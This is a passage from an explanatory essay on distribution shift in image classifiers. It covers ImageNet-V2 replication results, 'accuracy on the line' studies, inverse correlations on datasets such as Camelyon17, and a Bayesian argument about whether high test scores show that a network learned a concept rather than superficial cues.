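| Dataset and classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
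| CIFAR-10, 110-layer residual network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer residual network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

A straight line described the relationship well. In percentages, it was

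new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

Both slopes are greater than 1, so more accurate networks lost fewer percentage points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this conclusion depends on whether one compares percentage points lost or the ratio of error rates. The best network's error rate rose by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features classifier's rose by a factor of 1.9, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

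The size of the drop counts against the objection, because the new photographs were meant to resemble the old ones. Chance could account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was small differences in how people had selected the images. When they took the ten pictures per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet images.

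### A bias in how the new images were selected

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching step in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The Flickr candidates included many doubtful pictures, so a candidate with a high selection frequency was often a mediocre picture that its ten workers happened to select more often than other workers would have. ImageNet's creators had already filtered the original images for quality, so an original image with the same measured frequency was probably better.

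Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time. The selected fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will probably land tails.

Engstrom and colleagues checked for this bias by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the networks would have been if the two sets had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The relationship between accuracy on the two sets was still linear, but its slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the corrected results are no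 longer evidence that better networks lose less accuracy.

The correction removes much of the difficulty for the objection, because networks apparently do almost as well on new photographs that match the originals as on the originals themselves. But it also makes the new set, ImageNet-V2, a weaker test of the objection, because the more closely the set matches the original, the more likely it is to contain the same superficial cues.

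### The linear relationship on other datasets

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same relationship on sources that differed more. They trained over 3,000 classifiers, varying the design, settings, training time and amount of training data, and plotted each classifier's accuracy on the source it was trained on against its accuracy on a different one.

They first rescaled each accuracy with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and brings the relationship closer to a straight line. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the rescaled accuracies on the new images that a straight line accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

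| Training images | New test images | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A later re-creation of its test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after prior training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
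| Wildlife photographs, no prior training | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The results for satellite images support the objection especially well because they come from a practical task in which both the years and the standard of success changed. A researcher could have predicted a network's accuracy on the later images quite precisely from its accuracy on the earlier ones.

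The relationship did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection. The new images came from a different hospital, with different staining and imaging. Among networks that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and altering the training images in various ways reduced the spread without eliminating it.

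Miller and colleagues do not claim that the relationship holds for every change of source. They point out that it fails for adversarial examples, because even accurate networks have little or no resistance to them after ordinary training.

### What the line leaves open

A correlation across many classifiers does not show how any one of them works. Recht and colleagues illustrate this, though not on purpose, with a simple model of why the line appears. Each classifier has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is

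Φ(*s* − τ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below *z*. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit function is the inverse of Φ, so it turns this accuracy into (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a linear function of *s*. The rescaled accuracy on a second test set, with a different μ and σ, is also linear in *s*, so plotting the two rescaled accuracies against each other gives a straight line.

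Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation, but it shows that accuracies on the two test sets can fall on a line whatever the skill consists of. A network's skill could be recognising hulls or detecting water, provided it works on both test sets.

Real data on older classifiers support the same point. Miller and colleagues found that methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, fell on the same line as deep networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier's test score therefore predicts its accuracy on new images by the same formula, though few people would say that it has the concept of a ship.

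Another of their experiments suggests that networks on the line do depend partly on patterns specific to the source of their training data. Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training. These networks had learned nothing from CIFAR-10, so they could not have learned patterns from it that would favour its original test set over the re-created one. Relative to their original accuracy, they lost less accuracy on the re-created set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had therefore probably learned some patterns that worked less well on a near copy of its test set, although their ranking there was almost perfectly predictable.

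### Cues that survive in the new images

If the new images contain the same cues as the old ones, a network that relies on those cues will do well on both. For instance, small sets of frequencies remained useful on ImageNet-V2 but much less so on drawings and toys.

Gavrikov and Keuper used their 48 ResNet-50 networks to measure how well ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on increasingly different images. A rank correlation of 1 means that the networks rank in the same order by accuracy on both sets of images.

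| Test | Rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 |
| Two sets of photographs with artificial damage | 0.78 and 0.85 |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 0.68 |
| Photographs that are naturally hard to classify | 0.66 |
| Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.52 |
| Photographs with their textures replaced | Not significant |
| Adversarial attacks | Not significant |

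The ranking was almost the same on new photographs, but ImageNet accuracy did not predict accuracy when texture no longer indicated the class. This would be expected if the networks' ImageNet scores depended partly on texture and fine detail. It isn't proof, because some of the 48 networks had trained on repainted or adversarial images, which gave them an advantage on the last two tests. The correlation of 0.68 for sketches also supports the objection, because sketches lack most of the texture and colour of photographs. Whatever makes a network better on ImageNet often helps with sketches too.

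The later satellite images may also contain the same superficial cues as the training images. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a test set designed around such cues, points out that the later images do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. They are new mainly because they were taken several years later. If roads of a certain colour indicated a type of building in 2010, they may well have still done so in 2017.

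### Datasets where one accuracy rises as the other falls

In principle, test accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of image can move in opposite directions. This would happen if the new images reversed a cue such as the blue edge. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found it on Camelyon17.

They started with ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, 100 times, with ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the training data. In nearly all the networks, the versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one.

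The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small. To produce more varied classifiers, the researchers trained 24 final layers at a time and penalised them for depending on the same features. The inverse relationship then became obvious, although there was also a range in which both accuracies rose together. This suggests that a network can improve on both kinds of image up to a point, after which it gains on familiar images only by losing on new ones.

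Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed such patterns because of how they chose their networks. The inverse relationship disappeared when Teney's team plotted only the ordinary versions with ten passes of training and combined all ten networks in one graph. Many researchers also keep only the network with the highest accuracy on images from its own source, which excludes networks that might do better on images from other sources.

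This cannot explain all the straight lines. Miller and colleagues tested networks throughout training on CIFAR-10, including many with low accuracy, and the results still fell on the line. The type of new image must matter too. Teney and colleagues place ImageNet-V2 among the mildest changes, where accuracy on the original source predicts accuracy on the new images well.

They found inverse relationships to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. The two they present in most detail are less natural examples for image classifiers than Camelyon17, because one, Waterbirds, has pasted backgrounds and the other consists of text. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

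An inverse relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of image does not prove that networks rely on a superficial cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce this relationship. Shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex features that a network should have learned.

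### Which test sets could reveal reliance on a cue

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the harm done by spurious cues. On these benchmarks, accuracy on new images rises with accuracy on the training source, and ordinary training often does as well as any method designed to avoid such cues. In their view, this does not show that the cues do little harm, because a suitable test set must change the link between a cue and the label in a way that lowers the accuracy of networks relying on the cue.

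A change of source is not enough to meet this condition. Take again the hull rule, right for 95% of pictures everywhere, and the blue-edge rule, right for 98% in the training source but *q*% in a new one. Several networks each follow the blue edge on a random share *w* of the pictures and the hull on the rest. Their accuracies, in percent, are

original source: 95 + 3*w*

new source: 95 + (*q* − 95)*w*.

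Accuracy on the original source and accuracy on the new one rise together whenever the cue is more reliable than the hull on the new images, even if the cue is less reliable than before. If *q* is 96, the cue has become less reliable, but the networks that use it most are still the most accurate on both sources, and the accuracies lie exactly on a line that slopes upward. If *q* is 90, the line slopes downward, and the network that is most accurate on the original source is the least accurate on the new one.

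A handwritten-digit task in which colour predicts the label meets the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images, in which the link between colour and label has the same direction in two groups and the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods were accurate on the first two groups but did poorly on the third. Adding another group with the reversed link brought accuracy on the worst group much closer to that on the others.

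Salaudeen and colleagues' argument would become circular if researchers rejected every benchmark on which the two accuracies rise together, because no result could then count against the claim that networks rely on harmful cues. To avoid this, researchers need to name a cue and check the condition without looking at the networks' scores, for example by counting how often the blue edge appears with ships in the new pictures.

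An overall score can also hide a harmful change that affects only some of the new images. Suppose the cue still works in 90% of them and is reversed in the other 10%. Network A classifies 90% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly, while network B classifies 96% of the first and 30% of the second correctly. Overall, A scores 86.0% and B scores 89.4%, so B looks better on the new source even though it does much worse on the images where the cue is reversed.

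In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used their method, OODSelect, to find sets of images in widely used benchmarks for which the usual link between test accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of image does not hold. Finding such a set proves little by itself, because any search through thousands of images will find some that the better networks happen to get wrong. But they also report that the images in these sets have something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

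### Using a score to predict accuracy and to infer a concept

A test score can be evidence of how accurate the network will be on certain new images, and of whether it learned the concept. According to the objection, if the score predicts accuracy on those images, it must also be good evidence that the network learned the concept. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows why this does not follow.

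Let *C* be the hypothesis that a network classifies by the concept, *K* the hypothesis that it classifies by superficial cues, and *S* the observation that it scores at least 95% on an ordinary test. If these are the only two hypotheses, Bayes' rule says that

P(*C* | *S*) / P(*K* | *S*) = [P(*C*) / P(*K*)] × [P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | *K*)].

The score is therefore evidence that the network learned the concept only to the extent that a network relying on cues would have been less likely to reach that score. In the table, the probability of *C* before the test is 20%. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

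| P(*S* given concept) | P(*S* given cues) | Probability of *C* after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% |

In the last row, the high score makes it less likely that the classifier learned the concept. This could happen if the cue were more reliable than anything visible in the object, as the blue edge was more reliable than the hull.

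Someone who believes that high scores show concept learning therefore needs a reason to think that P(*S* | *K*) is low. The experiments with small patches, sparse pixels and wrong labels are relevant to this probability but don't determine it, because none of them measures how often ordinary training would produce a purely cue-based network with full accuracy.

Take the second row, where the probability of *C* is 27% after the ordinary test. The network now faces new photographs that keep most of the old cues, as ImageNet-V2 probably does. Suppose that it will do well on them with a probability of 0.9 if it uses the concept and 0.8 if it uses cues. The overall probability that it does well is

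0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.8 ≈ 0.83.

The ordinary score then predicts success on the new photographs well, even though the network probably did not learn the concept. If the network does succeed on them, the probability of *C* rises only from 27% to 30%.

A test that reverses the cue is far more informative. If a cue-based network had a 0.02 chance of passing and a concept-based one still had a 0.9 chance, a pass would raise the probability of *C* from 27% to 94%. But this assumes the researchers reversed the cue the network would have used. If they reversed the background and the network used compression traces, its chance of passing might be 0.8, and the result would be no more informative than the one on the new photographs.

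The calculation also leaves out networks that use both the concept and superficial cues. Such a network might do well on the ordinary test and on ImageNet-V2, and lose only part of its accuracy when the cues are reversed.
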